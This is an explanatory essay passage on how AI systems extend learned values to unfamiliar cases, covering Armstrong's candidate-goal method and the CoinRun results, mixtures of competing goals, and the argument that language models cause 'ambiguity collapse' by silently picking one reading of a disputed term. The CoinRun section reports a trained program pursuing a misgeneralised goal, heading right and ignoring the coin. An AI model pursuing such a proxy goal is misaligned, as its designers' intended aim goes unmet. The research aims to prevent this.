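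To find the candidates, the machine trains several classifiers. Each has to fit the labelled examples, and a penalty discourages them from giving related answers about a second, unlabelled set. The second set shows which features can vary independently. In pictures of a zero above a zero or a one above a one, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could just as well use the upper left curve of the top zero, or hundreds of other details. Separating the top digit from the bottom digit becomes useful only when the classifier sees a zero above a one.

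Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried this on a simple video game. They trained a program on levels where a coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going right earned the same rewards. Then they moved the coin to random places and tested the program on 50,000 new levels, and it kept going right. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin behind it.

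Their own system used pictures from 50 levels of the new kind, without receiving any rewards there, to produce two candidate goals, one corresponding to the coin and the other to the right-hand side. One version pursued the average of the two goals. For another, a person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the correct one.

| Program | Help with choosing the goal | Levels in which it got the coin |
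|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | none | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | none | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidate goals | none | 65.42% |
| The correct candidate goal | one human answer | 71.70% |

Without any human help, the cautious version did better than ordinary training, and one answer from a person improved the result further. The program that got this answer would also turn back for a coin it had passed, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not report how well a program trained on the true goal from the start would do, so we can't tell how many of those failures came from monsters and lava instead of a mistaken goal. They used a proprietary algorithm on one game, which had two obvious candidates for the goal.

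#### Acting on several candidates at once

Averaging worked in the game because a program can pick up the coin on its way to the right. Goals that compete for resources need a different mixture. Suppose a machine learned from videos of happy people and cannot tell whether it should make people happy or make videos of happy people. It has 100 units of resources, and each unit can produce 1,000 videos or one happy person. If it maximizes the total number of videos and happy people, it produces 100,000 videos and no happy people.

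Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the two scores, which gives each goal diminishing returns. The machine then does best by using 50 units on each goal, however few units each video takes, and makes 50 people happy. This avoids the worst outcome but wastes half the resources. With ten such candidate goals, the right one would get a tenth of the resources.

No mixture works when one candidate values what another opposes. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised this problem with an odd example based on Bitcoin's public ledger, which reaches a new record length almost every day. A machine that has seen someone try to increase their bank balance could conclude that they want it to be high, or that they want it to be high until the ledger reaches a certain length and low afterwards. Both conclusions fit all the behavior seen so far, but they conflict completely once the ledger reaches that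 length.

Armstrong agreed that concepts splinter like this all the time. He would dismiss most of the alternatives because human preferences don't suddenly reverse for no reason, and because people would say they don't want theirs to. That is reasonable for the bank balance, but it relies on human judgment about which changes are irrelevant, and people disagree about whether the loss of the brain is irrelevant to who is alive. If one candidate counts the patient as alive and the other considers continued treatment an insult to the dead, even a cautious machine has to choose, because the ventilator must be either on or off.

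#### Where the research stands

Armstrong told AXRP that asking a person is a stopgap for current systems, and that the greater challenge is getting the right continuation among the candidates at all. He thinks most of the problem is solved once a machine is choosing between happy people and videos of them.

Progress on generating candidates has been mixed. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address cases where the misleading feature accompanies the right one in every training example. Their method learns several concepts that fit the examples but disagree on some of the new, unlabelled cases. But *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that earlier methods of this kind were very sensitive to which unlabelled cases they used, and that generating more than two candidates brought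 no meaningful improvement. This dependence on unlabelled cases is a serious difficulty for the cases that matter most here. Photographs of cows in odd places are plentiful, but no uploaded minds exist, so a machine would have to rely on descriptions or imagined examples to learn how a mind could be separated from its body.

In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (August 31, 2026), Armstrong divides the human skill into noticing that a situation is unfamiliar, finding the concepts that bear on it, and weighing them. He thinks language models are good at the weighing but unreliable at the other two. One commenter replied that people tend to exaggerate how much worse than humans these models are at generalizing, and Armstrong conceded that there is strong evidence for both sides. He also acknowledges that the research is dangerous, because a machine that extends values well will probably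 extend other concepts well too and become more capable. He would still rather develop the skill early, in weaker machines, than try to add it to a powerful one. He lists solutions, small demonstrations and benchmarks among the program's intended outputs.

### Who should settle a disputed term?

A machine can ask its operator whether a brain-dead patient counts as alive, but the operator may not be entitled to decide. In the coin game, the designers' answer was correct by definition because they knew what they wanted, but an engineer at a software company has no such authority over who counts as alive.

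Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, worry that when a term has several legitimate readings, a language model will pick one without asking anyone, bypassing the ways people normally argue over its meaning. They call this "ambiguity collapse". Models tend to do this because training rewards confident answers over hedged ones, companies use models as classifiers that must return a label, and chat programs encourage people to ask once and accept the reply.

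People settle ambiguous terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that it is worse when a model does it. They point out that one model answers an enormous number of people, who tend to treat its reply as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague. Courts and medical bodies also give reasons under their own names, and others can appeal their decisions.

In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depicted "sex acts", which it had to remove. The Bible is a borderline case because some passages at least allude to sex acts, but a yes or no answer from the model doesn't show that. In an American insurance dispute, a judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". The model's answer was that it could be, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge would ordinarily compare several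 definitions and defend one of them in public.

The same thing can happen with the principles companies use to train their models. When other researchers asked a panel of models to apply a principle about benefiting humanity, the models disagreed in 85% of the scenarios. Those researchers wanted to rewrite the principles until the disagreement disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that could make things worse, because reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, and the question would look settled if every model gave the same answer.

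They also argue that leaving a term open can be useful. Diplomats write vague clauses so that governments with different aims can sign the same treaty, and the drafters of the American law on brain death left out a philosophical justification for much the same reason. Courts sometimes postpone a ruling until public debate has developed further.

Their remedies overlap with the methods for asking. Developers could train models to point out when a question has several readings, and programs could let users switch between a best guess and a list of alternatives. One proposal for content moderation has a model apply several paraphrases of the same policy to each post. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who wrote the policy, since the wording may need revision. This makes use of the inconsistency that made models look unreliable on insurance claims, but it misses any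 case that a model misjudges in the same way under every paraphrase.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how much harm ambiguity collapse does. They also grant that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. A chatbot can explain three meanings of "landscaping", but an insurer must pay the claim or refuse it. A machine in charge of a ventilator overnight is even less able to put off choosing, because leaving the ventilator on while it waits for an answer is already a choice.

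However, a machine can act without settling what the term means. It can take the option that is easiest to reverse, record that the question is still open, and pass it to someone with the authority to answer. The Dallas judge did something similar by ordering the hospital to keep the registered donor on a ventilator until a hearing. Even that order favored one side, because it preserved her organs.

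If a machine makes the same provisional choice in thousands of hospitals, that choice also becomes the rule in practice, even if nobody intended it. The people who would have to justify the rule, such as legislators or a hospital's ethics board, should therefore decide what the machine does while it waits. They can decide before the first patient arrives, and families can challenge the decision.
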